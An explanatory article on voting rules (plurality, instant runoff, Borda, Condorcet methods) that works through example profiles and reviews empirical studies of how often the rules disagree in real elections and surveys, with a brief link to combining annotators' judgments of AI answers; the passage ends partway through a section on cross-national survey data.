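# How often voting rules disagree on real preference data, and what this means for pooling annotators' judgments

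## What are the rules, and what counts as a disagreement?

A voting rule is a procedure for choosing one option for a group based on its members' preferences. With two options, the obvious rule is to choose the one more people prefer. With three or more, there are several sensible rules, and they can produce different winners from the same votes. In eighteenth-century France, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, the founders of voting theory, began a debate over which rule is right that remains unsettled.

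The same problem arises outside elections. Motor racing combines a season of race results to choose one champion. Companies that build AI language models ask people to compare a model's answers, then have to combine their conflicting judgments into something a model can learn from. In each case someone picks a rule, sometimes without realizing it. How much the choice matters depends on how often the rules give different results, which only data can show.

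### The ballots and the rules

A ranked ballot is one person's ordering of the alternatives, best first, so A-C-B means A over C over B. A profile is all the ballots over one set of alternatives, whether from voters or from annotators judging a model's answers. N(x, y) is the number of ballots in a profile that put x above y. If N(x, y) is larger than N(y, x), x beats y head to head.

Plurality elects the alternative with the most first places and ignores the rest of the ballot. Plurality runoff keeps the two alternatives with the most first places and elects whichever of them beats the other head to head. France elects its president in roughly this way, except that voters vote again in the second round. Instant runoff voting (IRV, also known as the Hare rule or ranked-choice voting) removes the alternative with the fewest first places, transfers each of those ballots to the next remaining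 alternative on it, and repeats until one alternative holds a majority of the ballots still in play.

With three alternatives, plurality runoff and IRV pick the same winner, because removing the last of three is the same as keeping the top two, but with four they can pick different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a profile of 19 ballots: 7 A-B-C-D, 5 B-C-D-A, 4 D-B-C-A and 3 C-D-A-B. Plurality runoff keeps A and B, and A wins 10 to 9. IRV first removes C, and C's 3 ballots go to D, raising D's total from 4 to 7. It then removes B, whose 5 ballots also go to D, and D beats A 12 to 7.

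The Borda count gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it on each ballot. With three alternatives, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. The alternative with the highest total wins. The Borda total of an alternative x also equals the sum of N(x, y) over all opponents y, which is the number of votes x receives across its head-to-head contests.

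Condorcet looked at the same contests but cared only about who wins them. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one head to head, and a Condorcet rule is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. There are many such rules because a profile need not have a Condorcet winner, and they differ in what they do then:

- Copeland scores each alternative by its head-to-head wins minus its losses and elects the highest score.
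- Minimax finds, for each alternative x, the largest N(y, x) that any opponent y gets against it, and elects the alternative for which this number is smallest. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, gloss the winner as the candidate with the "smallest worst head-to-head loss".
- Kemeny chooses a whole ranking. It takes every possible ordering of the alternatives, counts the pairs on which that ordering and each ballot differ, adds up the counts, and picks the ordering with the smallest sum. The alternative at the top wins. An ordering that leaves a Condorcet winner lower down can't have the smallest sum, since moving that alternative to the top would always reduce it.

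Some datasets use other ballots. In approval voting, each voter marks every alternative they find acceptable, and the alternative with the most marks wins. In score voting (or range voting), each voter gives every alternative a number from a fixed scale, and the highest average wins. An analyst can derive a ranking from a voter's scores, apart from ties, but cannot recover scores from a ranking. Scores and the rankings derived from them may also favor different alternatives. In a five-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with scores from 0 to 4, A averages 2.6, C 2.4 and B 1.8, so A wins under score voting. Yet three of the five voters score C above both A and B, so C is the Condorcet winner.

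### One set of ballots, three winners

Take 100 voters and three alternatives, with these ballots:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 38 | A-C-B |
| 34 | B-C-A |
| 18 | C-B-A |
| 10 | C-A-B |

A has 38 first-place votes, B has 34 and C has 28, so plurality elects A. IRV removes C. Of C's 28 ballots, 18 go to B and 10 to A, so B wins 52 to 48. Plurality runoff also elects B.

Head to head, though, C beats A by 62 to 38 and B by 66 to 34. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, and Copeland, minimax and Kemeny all elect it. Borda does too, giving C 62 + 66 = 128 points and A and B 86 each. Nobody ranks C last, while 52 voters rank A last and 48 rank B last. C is the compromise candidate, so this can be called the compromise profile. IRV eliminates C first because it has the fewest first-place votes. McCune and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a similar profile, in which plurality,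 IRV and the Condorcet rules also elect three different candidates.

Borda and the Condorcet rules disagree on a second profile, the majority profile, in which 55 voters rank the candidates A-B-C, 35 rank them B-C-A, and 10 rank them C-B-A. More than half of the voters put A first, so plurality elects A and IRV stops in the first round with A. A also beats each rival by 55 to 45, so every Condorcet rule elects A. Borda elects B, because it adds up each candidate's votes across its two pairwise contests. A gets 55 votes in each contest, for 110 points, while B gets 45 against A and 90 against C, for 135. C finishes with 55.

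People disagree about whether that is a fault in Borda. A majority prefers A to every other option, and many people think A should therefore win. But 45 voters put A last and none put B last. Zwicker (2016), in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, notes that some describe Borda as a compromise that takes minority views into account even against a united majority. C's effect on the result is more awkward. Only 10 voters put C first and it has no prospect of winning, yet if C withdraws, Borda elects A by 55 points to 45, even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

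All of these rules can also produce a full ranking. Plurality, Borda and Copeland rank alternatives by score, minimax ranks them by their worst head-to-head result, and the runoff rules rank them by how late they are eliminated. Kemeny produces a ranking directly.

| Rule | Compromise profile | Majority profile |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Plurality runoff, IRV | B, A, C | A, B, C |
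| Borda | C, then A and B tied | B, A, C |
| Copeland, Kemeny | C, B, A | A, B, C |
| Minimax | C, A, B | A, B, C |

### When majorities run in a circle

Both of those profiles have a Condorcet winner. The smallest profile with strict majorities and no Condorcet winner has three ballots, ranked A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever alternative wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative to it.

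Every ranked rule above returns a three-way tie on the three-ballot cycle because the cycle is symmetrical. Zwicker gives a larger, slightly lopsided version with 304 ballots: 102 A-B-C, 101 B-C-A, 100 C-A-B and one C-B-A. The majorities still form a cycle, with A beating B by 202 to 102, B beating C by 203 to 101, and C beating A by 202 to 102. Plurality elects A by one vote. Borda elects B with 305 points, against 304 for A and 303 for C. Copeland ties all three, since each has one win and one loss, and minimax ties A and B.

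The Condorcet rules are interchangeable only where a Condorcet winner exists. Analysts often report "the Condorcet winner" without saying which Condorcet rule they mean. This is harmless when cycles are rare, but in a dataset with many cycles the choice of rule would affect the results. McCune and colleagues use minimax, but they point out that the choice makes no difference to their results because more than 99% of their simulated elections have a Condorcet winner.

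### What theorists proved and what they left open

Examples like these could be rare, but theorists have shown that no better rule can eliminate them. Condorcet published a profile of 81 ballots in 1785: 30 A-B-C, 1 A-C-B, 29 B-A-C, 10 B-C-A, 10 C-A-B and 1 C-B-A. A is the Condorcet winner, though it beats B by only 41 to 40. Borda elects B, 109 points to 101. Changing the points doesn't help, because A has 31 first places and 39 seconds, while B has 39 firsts and 31 seconds. A can overtake B only if a second place is worth more than a first. Plurality is also a points rule, with one point for a first place and nothing for the rest, and it elects B too. IRV elects A, because C's 11 ballots split 10 to 1 in A's favour. Here IRV agrees with the Condorcet rules and disagrees with Borda, the reverse of what happens in the compromise profile.

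The mathematician Donald Saari has used the same 81 ballots to defend B. He sets aside 30 ballots that form a perfect cycle (10 each of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B) and 3 more that form a cycle in the other direction, because he argues that the ballots in a cycle cancel out. That leaves 28 ballots for B-A-C and 20 for A-B-C, so B wins. A supporter of Condorcet can reply that 41 of the 81 voters prefer A to B, and that the voters in the cycles are like any others. The two sides disagree about what the group's choice ought to mean, not about the arithmetic.

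Peter Fishburn generalised the example in 1974. He proved that for any number m of alternatives from three upwards, there is a profile in which every points rule places at least m − 2 alternatives above the Condorcet winner. With ten alternatives, the one that beats all the others head to head can finish ninth. Zwicker describes another difference between points rules and Condorcet rules. If two districts count their ballots separately and both elect x, it seems obvious that x should win when they pool their ballots, and under any points rule x does. No Condorcet rule can guarantee this with three or more alternatives, so anyone choosing a rule has to give up either this property or the guarantee of electing the Condorcet winner when there is one.

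But a proof of this kind needs only one profile, so it doesn't show how often similar profiles occur. For a long time the closest thing to an estimate came from calculations under impartial culture, which assumes that each voter's ranking is drawn independently and that all rankings are equally likely. Hardly anyone believes this of real voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether the procedures really lead to different outcomes as an open practical question, and reports that Michael Regenwetter and his colleagues found that plurality, Borda and the Condorcet rules agreed perfectly on data from a variety of elections. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered 7,582 sets of rankings, mostly from outside politics (sports results, music charts, university tables), and concluded that such agreement is not universal.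 They write that it seems to hold where there is a Condorcet winner or where voters greatly outnumber alternatives.

### Counting disagreements

The disagreement rate of two rules on a dataset is the share of profiles in which they elect different winners. Suppose a dataset consists of the compromise profile, the majority profile and the three-ballot cycle. Plurality and Borda elect different winners in the first two, and both return the same three-way tie in the third. Their disagreement rate is 67% if a shared tie counts as agreement, and 100% if the analyst excludes tied profiles.

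Researchers often report a different measure, Condorcet efficiency, which is the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner in which a given rule elects that winner. Plurality, IRV and Borda each have an efficiency of 50% on the tiny dataset. Plurality and IRV do not elect the Condorcet winner in the compromise profile, and Borda does not elect it in the majority profile. Condorcet rules have an efficiency of 100% by definition. Efficiency excludes profiles with no Condorcet winner, so their share, here one in three, is a separate figure.

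The two kinds of figure are related. Let q be the share of profiles without a Condorcet winner, e the efficiency of some rule, and d the rate at which that rule and a particular Condorcet rule disagree when there is no Condorcet winner. Their overall disagreement rate is then

$$(1-q)(1-e) + q\,d.$$

If 5% of profiles lack a Condorcet winner and Borda has an efficiency of 95%, Borda and Copeland disagree in between 4.75% and 9.75% of profiles, depending on d. Efficiency is much less useful for comparing two rules that both sometimes fail to elect the Condorcet winner. Suppose plurality and IRV each elect the Condorcet winner in 90% of the profiles that have one. Their disagreement rate in those profiles could be anywhere from 0%, if they fail in the same profiles and elect the same alternative each time, to 20%, if they never fail in the same profile.

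Winners are also only the top line of the output. In the compromise profile Copeland and minimax both elect C, but Copeland puts B second and minimax puts A second. For an election to a single office this is irrelevant. For a league table or a ranking of universities it may be most of what people look at. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation between the two output rankings,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

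where m is the number of alternatives and $d_i$ is the difference between the positions that the two rankings give to alternative i. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Copeland and minimax score 0.5 on the compromise profile despite electing the same winner. Plurality and Copeland score −1.

Rules that elect different winners must also produce different rankings, but rules can agree on the winner and still rank the other alternatives differently. Full rankings therefore disagree at least as often as winners do, and usually more often. Boehmer and Schaar found much less consensus on rankings than on winners, partly because they cut every profile down to 15 alternatives and 30 ballots. With so few ballots, plurality has little information for ordering the alternatives that hardly anyone puts first.

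A sentence such as "voting rules disagree 10% of the time" therefore means little by itself, partly because the rate depends on which rules are compared. On the same collection of profiles, Boehmer and Schaar found that IRV and plurality runoff elected the same winner 96% of the time (a 4% disagreement rate), while Borda and plurality did so 74% of the time (a 26% disagreement rate).

The number of alternatives affects the disagreement rate just as much. With two alternatives, every ranked rule described here reduces to majority rule, so the rate is zero. Plurality runoff and IRV can differ only when there are at least four. The number is partly up to the analyst, who may drop minor candidates before running the rules. In the majority profile, Borda disagrees with all the other rules, but dropping C makes them all agree.

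Exact ties are rare in a city election with 100,000 ballots, but a panel of three or five judges will produce them often. Zwicker gives a theorem on when ties are unavoidable. If the number of ballots is divisible by some whole number greater than one and no greater than the number of alternatives, then any rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and never elects an alternative that every voter ranks below some particular other one, must produce a tie for some set of ballots. Boehmer and Schaar break ties by a fixed order of the alternatives, which is simple but can create an agreement or a disagreement that the ballots don't contain. If one rule returns A and B tied and another returns B alone, the two rules disagree when ties are broken alphabetically but agree when the order is reversed. Incomplete ballots also require a choice, because Borda totals depend on how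 many points an unranked candidate receives.

Whether a Condorcet winner exists can depend on how ties are treated. With 30 ballots, a head-to-head contest can end 15 to 15. Boehmer and Schaar call an alternative a strong Condorcet winner if it beats every other one, and a weak one if it beats or ties every other. In their data, 86% of profiles have a strong Condorcet winner and another 8% have only a weak one. The share of profiles without a Condorcet winner is therefore 14% if only strong winners count and 6% if weak ones count too.

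## How often do the rules disagree in public elections?

Boehmer and Schaar's profiles have only 30 ballots each, so ties can easily occur. Public elections have thousands of ballots, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and nearly all of these elections have a Condorcet winner. In every large collection of public elections described below, at least 98.7% have one.

To recount an election under a different rule, a researcher needs the rankings on each ballot. Plurality elections don't provide these, because voters mark only one name. American jurisdictions that use IRV often publish a cast vote record, an anonymized file of each voter's ranking, and researchers have obtained similar files from Scotland and Australia. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from places that had already adopted ranked ballots.

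The largest study to recount elections under different rules is *Empirical Investigation of Ranked Voting Methods* (2025), by David McCune, Ismar Volić and six colleagues for the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy. It applies plurality, plurality runoff, IRV, several versions of Borda, several Condorcet rules and a few others to about 4,000 elections, roughly half of them political. The study's data site, *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, covers 567 American, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish elections, with a heat map for each country showing how often each pair of rules elects the same winner. The Institute says that IRV and the Condorcet rules agree "an overwhelming amount of the time" and that choosing between them therefore makes little practical difference, but it does not claim this about plurality or Borda.

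McCune and McCune (2022), in *Does the Choice of Preferential Voting Method Matter?*, compared seven rules on more than 200 American elections: plurality, plurality runoff, IRV, a Condorcet rule, two versions of Borda, and Bucklin voting, which counts first-place votes, then adds second places, then third places, until a candidate has votes from more than half the voters. They concluded that the choice of rule matters less often than much of the theoretical literature suggests. Because that literature suggests a lot of disagreement, the rules could still disagree fairly often.

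### Plurality against the rest, and the rest among themselves

People who ask whether the voting rule matters may want to know whether plurality would have elected someone else. Or they may take ranked ballots for granted and want to know whether it matters how officials count them. The answers are quite different, and Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, give enough detail to separate them. They recounted 521 single-seat elections, of which 452 were political and 69 came from trade unions and similar organizations. Turned from agreement into disagreement, their figures are:

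| Pair | 452 political elections | All 521 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and IRV | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| Plurality and Condorcet winner | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| Plurality and Borda | 8.6% | 10.6% |
| Plurality and Baldwin | 11.1% | 13.1% |
| IRV and Condorcet winner | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Borda and Baldwin | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Borda and Condorcet winner | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| IRV and Borda | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Baldwin and Condorcet winner | 5.8% | 6.8% |
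| IRV and Baldwin | 6.6% | 8.3% |

The rows with a Condorcet winner leave out the few elections that have none. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest Borda total, recalculates the totals, and repeats until one candidate remains.

In the political elections, plurality differs from each of the other rules 7% to 11% of the time. IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner in only 1.6%, or about 7 elections out of 450, which fits the Institute's finding. But the ranked rules disagree with each other more often than that figure suggests. All the rules elect the same candidate in 88.1% of the elections, which leaves about 54 where at least two of them differ. IRV and Baldwin differ in about 30 of those 54, so the choice of rule would still matter in more than half of them if plurality were excluded.

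Some of this comes from incomplete ballots. If every voter ranked every candidate, Baldwin's rule would always elect the Condorcet winner, and its rate in the table would be zero. The rate is 5.8% because many voters rank only some of the candidates, and those they leave off earn no Borda points. Incomplete ballots probably also explain some of Borda's 4.4%. These ballots can be scored in several ways, and Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, tested Borda variants on more than 400 American elections.

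To calculate the plurality results, Calia and colleagues count each voter's first-ranked candidate as their vote, but they acknowledge that people might choose differently if they knew they had only one vote. A supporter of a minor candidate can safely rank that candidate first under IRV, but may not want to vote for them under plurality. The 6.9% is therefore the share of elections in which the candidate with the most first-place rankings lost under IRV. It is harder to know how often a real plurality election would have elected someone other than the IRV winner.

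Calia and colleagues also removed losing candidates one at a time in 444 elections, some of them in large organizations, and checked whether the winner changed. It changed in 29 elections under plurality (6.5%), 8 under Borda, 5 under IRV and none under Baldwin. Dropping a minor candidate before counting is therefore much more likely to change the result under plurality than under IRV.

All of these rates depend on the mix of elections. Plurality and IRV disagree in 20% of the 69 trade-union-type elections, about three times the political rate. Calia and colleagues suspect that the political set contains more one-sided elections. It includes the 2020 Democratic presidential primary in Hawaii, which Joe Biden won easily after Bernie Sanders, his last remaining rival, had withdrawn.

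Results look broadly similar in multi-seat elections. In 27 of these elections, with 98 seats in total, 88.8% of the seats went to the same candidates under plurality, IRV, Borda and Baldwin, each adapted to fill several seats. Plurality and IRV agreed on 95.9% of the seats, and plurality and Borda on 89.8%.

### How often is there a Condorcet winner, and how often does IRV miss it?

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in elections from all three countries:

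| Collection | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |

The American set includes 28 officer elections from the American Psychological Association, and the other 510 elections were for local, state or federal office between 2004 and 2024. The figure is also 0.4% in Calia and colleagues' 452 political elections. Cycles are far more common in the online polls that Todd and Volić also examined, but about three-quarters of those polls still have a Condorcet winner.

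Scottish council elections differ in that most wards elect three or four councillors at once, and a party may put up several candidates. They use the single transferable vote, a proportional method related to IRV. The recount treats each ward as if it had one seat, although most voters were ranking candidates for several. Only 13 of the 1,128 Scottish elections on the Institute's site have a candidate with a majority of first places. The Institute's researchers also made a version of the data that keeps one candidate per party, to bring the ballots closer to those of a single-seat race.

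In the compromise profile, IRV misses the Condorcet winner because that candidate has the fewest first-place votes. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, point out that this is the only way it can happen with three candidates, since a Condorcet winner who survives the first round always wins the second. With more candidates, IRV still misses the Condorcet winner only if it eliminates that candidate before the final round.

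Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, searched for such cases in 182 American elections for public office. One election had no Condorcet winner. In the other 181, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner twice, a rate of 1.1%. They excluded every election in which a candidate won a majority of first-place votes, because that candidate also wins under IRV and every Condorcet rule. They estimated that there were easily another 100 such elections, and including 100 lowers the rate to 0.7%.

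The two elections were the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, and the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House. Todd and Volić discuss the same two. If these are the only such cases among their 536 American elections with a Condorcet winner, the rate in that set is just under 0.4%.

Other counts look inconsistent with this, but most of the differences have dull explanations:

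- McCune and McCune found one American election without a Condorcet winner, as did Graham-Squire and McCune, while Todd and Volić have two. The extra one is an Oakland school board race from November 2022, and Graham-Squire and McCune's Oakland data stop in 2020.
- McCune and Wilson mention another American miss, in Moab, Utah, in 2021. That was a multi-winner city council election, so it doesn't appear in lists of single-winner cases.
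- McCune and Wilson's American sample has 401 elections against the 567 on the Institute's site. They kept only contests with at least three official candidates.

Calia and colleagues found seven elections in which IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner, which is harder to reconcile with the two that Graham-Squire and McCune found. Most of Calia and colleagues' political ballots came from a repository maintained by the advocacy group FairVote, which also supplied much of the data for the other American studies. Some of the difference may arise because their collection also includes ballots from the British Labour Party and some Vermont precincts, and some because the studies treated incomplete or spoiled ballots differently. The lower count is probably more reliable for American public office, because Graham-Squire and McCune name both elections and give the ballot totals. With either count,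 IRV elects the Condorcet winner more than 98% of the time.

Australia has at least one miss, the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, New South Wales, which McCune and Wilson identify in their set of 325 elections.

McCune and Wilson also reduced each election to IRV's last three candidates and counted how often the IRV winner had the lowest Borda total. When they split the points for unranked places evenly, this happened in none of the 325 Australian elections, none of the 401 American ones and 4 of the 1,128 Scottish ones. So IRV and Borda do disagree in public elections, but IRV hardly ever elects the finalist that Borda puts last.

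### The American cases

Four American elections come up repeatedly in this literature. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in two of them, and the other two had no Condorcet winner.

| Election | Plurality | Plurality runoff | IRV | Borda | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Wright | Kiss | Kiss | Montroll | Montroll |
| Alaska US House, August 2022 | Peltola | Peltola | Peltola | Begich | Begich |
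| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 (last three candidates) | Arab | Worlobah | Worlobah | Arab or Worlobah | None |
| Oakland school director, 2022 | Resnick | Resnick | Hutchinson | Hutchinson or Resnick | None |

Almost 9,000 people voted in Burlington. The Republican Kurt Wright had 2,953 first-choice votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss 2,586, the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,063, the independent Dan Smith 1,306, and others a few dozen. After Smith and the minor candidates were eliminated, Wright had 3,297 votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. IRV therefore eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064.

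Montroll would have beaten either Kiss or Wright head to head, by 4,067 votes to 3,477 against Kiss and 4,597 to 3,668 against Wright. Montroll also had the highest Borda total in Calia and colleagues' count, with 26,162 against 23,405 for Kiss and 23,046 for Wright. As in the compromise profile from the previous section, three kinds of rule give three different winners. If Wright had not run, IRV would have elected Montroll, so voters who ranked Wright first and Montroll second would have got a result they preferred. Burlington repealed IRV in 2010, then brought it back for city council elections in 2021.

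Alaska's August 2022 special election had one Democrat, Mary Peltola, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Peltola had 75,799 first-place votes, Palin 58,974 and Begich 53,810. IRV eliminated Begich. Of his ballots, 27,070 went to Palin, 15,478 went to Peltola and 11,262 ranked nobody else. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044.

Begich beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,621 and Peltola by 87,888 to 79,458, according to totals added up from Graham-Squire and McCune's ballot counts. Borda also elects Begich, however one scores the incomplete ballots. Unlike in Burlington, plurality and IRV agree here, so comparing only those two rules would show no disagreement. The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a fourth who took less than 2% of the vote. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, and IRV elected her.

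The 2021 race for the Ward 2 city council seat in Minneapolis had five candidates. When three remained, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. IRV eliminated Gordon, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 19 votes, 4,056 to 4,037.

The majorities form a cycle. Worlobah beats Arab by those 19 votes, Arab beats Gordon by 225, and Gordon beats Worlobah by 73. Few rules give a stable answer on ballots like these. Plurality elects Arab among the final three, but Todd and Volić report that Worlobah had the most first-place votes in the full field of five. Borda elects Arab if unranked candidates get no points, but Worlobah moves from last to first if a ballot ranking only one candidate gives one point to each of the other two.

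Even the minimax winner depends on how the rule measures a candidate's worst head-to-head result. If it counts the most votes any opponent gets against the candidate, Worlobah wins with the lowest count, 4,037, compared with 4,099 for Arab and 4,324 for Gordon. Arab wins if the rule uses the margin of defeat, because Arab's only loss is by 19 votes. On complete ballots the two versions always agree.

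Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, so some people who wanted to rank all five could not. McCune (2023) notes in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* that the cycle might have disappeared if they had been able to.

In Oakland's 2022 race for District 4 school director, voters could rank all three official candidates. Excluding write-ins, Nick Resnick had 10,015 first-choice votes, Mike Hutchinson 8,227 and Pecolia Manigo 8,190. IRV eliminates Manigo, who is 37 votes behind Hutchinson, and Hutchinson then beats Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. But Manigo beats Hutchinson head to head by 11,370 to 11,322, and Resnick beats Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, so the three head-to-head results form a cycle.

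With three candidates, plurality runoff and IRV always pick the same winner. They differed here because write-in candidates received 269 first-place votes, in effect adding a fourth candidate. Before any eliminations, Resnick had 9,977 first-place votes, Manigo 8,176 and Hutchinson 8,147. Plurality runoff keeps only the top two, so it eliminates Hutchinson, and Resnick beats Manigo. IRV removes the write-ins first. Enough of their ballots then go to Hutchinson to put him ahead of Manigo, and he wins. McCune knows of no other ranked-choice election where a small number of write-in ballots made this difference, and says the two rules rarely differ in real elections.

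The Borda result is just as sensitive to whether write-ins are included and how unranked candidates are scored. Without the write-ins, Resnick beats Hutchinson by 24,517 points to 23,743 if unranked candidates get nothing, but Hutchinson beats Manigo by 29,329 to 29,190 under the more generous scoring. With the write-ins, Hutchinson wins under both scorings. Copeland ties all three candidates, and minimax elects Hutchinson.

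The county first announced the wrong winner. Its software was set to ignore, in the first round of counting, any ballot whose first ranking was blank or a write-in. That affected 235 ballots and left Hutchinson 41 votes behind Manigo, so the software eliminated Hutchinson and Resnick won, which happened to match the plurality runoff result. Resnick resigned after the county found the mistake, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

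### When the Condorcet rules disagree with each other

Minneapolis and Oakland are also the only two American elections in Todd and Volić's collection where the choice of Condorcet rule could matter. There are 14 such Scottish elections, for a total of 16 out of 1,936. Todd and Volić ran minimax and two other Condorcet rules, ranked pairs and Schulze, on all 16, and the three rules elected the same candidate every time, apart from ties. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because in a simple cycle of three candidates all three rules amount to ignoring the weakest of the three majorities, which almost guarantees the same winner.

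Todd and Volić's rule, BallotRank, which adapts Google's PageRank algorithm to elections, picked the same winner as the other rules in only 6 of the 16. In the West Garioch ward of Aberdeenshire in 2022, for instance, three candidates formed a cycle. The standard rules elect Sam Payne, while BallotRank elects Hazel Smith or Moray Grant, depending on the value of one parameter. In the real election, the ward had three seats, and these three candidates won them.

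Cycles can also occur only among the losing candidates, so that there is still a Condorcet winner but the rest of the ranking is ambiguous. McCune and McCune found this in two New York City council primaries from 2021, in districts 27 and 32.

### Close elections

Calia and colleagues tested whether IRV and Baldwin disagree more often in close elections, measuring closeness by the gap between the two highest Borda totals. The two rules disagreed in 25 of 430 elections. All but a few of the 25 were among the closest elections in the set, and in all 25 the runner-up had at least half of the winner's Borda total. The chance of disagreement is therefore higher than the overall rate in a close race and lower in a lopsided one.

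But an election can be close without a small Borda gap. In Burlington, Kiss's Borda total was more than 10% below Montroll's, and in Alaska the gap between Begich and Peltola was almost as wide. Who finished third decided both elections. Montroll missed the final pairing by 428 votes, and Begich by 5,164 out of about 188,600, or 2.7%.

In very close races, how officials read flawed ballots can matter as much as which voting rule they use. McCune describes a 2021 city council election in Portland, Maine, where the IRV count ended with Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez tied at 8,529 votes each. Some voters had given two candidates the same rank. Portland ignores everything on a ballot from that point on, whereas Minneapolis skips the faulty rank and reads the next one. Under the Minneapolis practice, Mazer would have won the count by 8,552 to 8,539. Portland held a hand recount, which put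 Rodriguez ahead by a few votes, and he took the seat when Mazer decided not to go to court over the ballots still in dispute.

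## How often do they disagree in surveys and society elections?

Ranked ballots are often incomplete, and they don't show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to the next. In a survey, researchers can ask people to judge every candidate, even in countries that have never used ranked ballots. They can also ask for the scores or approvals that some rules need. But most of these surveys have only about a thousand respondents, whose answers don't decide an election.

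Cycles are about as rare in surveys as in public elections. Disagreement between rules varies much more, from well under 1% of profiles to almost a quarter.

### Scores for German politicians

In the Politbarometer, a German opinion survey run about monthly since 1977, respondents score politicians from −5 to 5. In *What difference does a voting rule make?*, Song (2023) turned 1,022 of these surveys into profiles, added 115 local American elections with ranked ballots, and counted how often pairs of rules elected different winners. Disagreement rates ranged from 0.39% to 24.41%.

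Two other publications give figures in between. Tideman's *Choosing among the Variety of proposed Voting Reforms* (2023) reports that IRV and the Condorcet rules differed in 26 of the 1,022 surveys. In his doctoral dissertation, *Three Empirical Analyses of Voting* (2022), Song tested IRV and plurality on 806 surveys that have a Condorcet winner.

| Pair | Profiles | Different winners |
|---|---|---|
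| Minimax and STAR | Song's 2023 data | 0.39% |
| IRV and Condorcet winner | 806 surveys | 2.36% |
| IRV and Condorcet rules | 1,022 surveys | 2.54% |
| Plurality and Condorcet winner | 806 surveys | 9.31% |
| Plurality and approval | Song's 2023 data | 24.41% |

STAR ("score then automatic runoff") keeps the two candidates with the highest average scores and elects whichever of them more voters score higher. It therefore elects the Condorcet winner whenever that candidate has one of the two highest averages. American ranked ballots contain no scores, so the 0.39% presumably comes from the surveys alone, where it amounts to 4 of 1,022 cases.

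Scores and majorities seldom conflict in these surveys. In his dissertation, Song compared 55,321 pairs of politicians, each pair from the same survey. The two politicians had different median scores in 41,512 pairs, and the one with the lower median won the head-to-head contest in only 213 of those (about 0.5%).

Plurality and approval disagree much more often. The average survey lists 10.6 politicians, so first choices can be split among many of them, and a politician whom many respondents like but few like best can win under approval and do badly under plurality. Some of the 24.41% may also come from turning scores into votes, because the scale from −5 to 5 doesn't mark where approval begins, and a respondent who gives two politicians the same top score has no single first choice.

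The survey rates for IRV and plurality are a little higher than the 1.6% and 7.3% that Calia and colleagues found in political elections. Song's dissertation also covers 172 American elections, in which IRV missed the Condorcet winner 0.6% of the time and plurality 5.2%. Those elections had 5.4 candidates on average, about half as many as the surveys, which may explain part of the gap. Unlike the elections, some surveys included retired politicians and foreign leaders, such as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and Song describes the surveys as close to a general popularity poll.

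All 115 American elections in the 2023 study and all but one of the 1,022 surveys have a Condorcet winner. Two Condorcet rules can therefore disagree in at most one survey, or 0.1%. The 0.39% must be the lowest disagreement rate among pairs with at most one Condorcet rule. Tideman gives 2.54% as the lowest rate, apparently because he leaves out STAR.

Respondents often skip politicians they don't know. For the IRV and plurality comparisons in his dissertation, Song assumed that voters are wary of unknown politicians, so he ranked skipped politicians below everyone the respondent had scored. Of the 811 surveys he started with, 5 had no Condorcet winner, because one had a cycle among the leading candidates and four had a tie for first place. That is 0.6%, compared with 0.1% in the larger set. IRV's rate is nearly the same in both sets.

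### National elections in 59 countries

In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) looked for cycles in 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Their data come from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, in which national research teams ask voters a common set of questions after each election. The 424,413 respondents each rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like.

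Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings, with unrated parties at the bottom, and treated each country as a single district. They compared parties in 212 parliamentary elections and candidates in 41 presidential ones. They left out most American presidential elections because the surveys asked about only two candidates.

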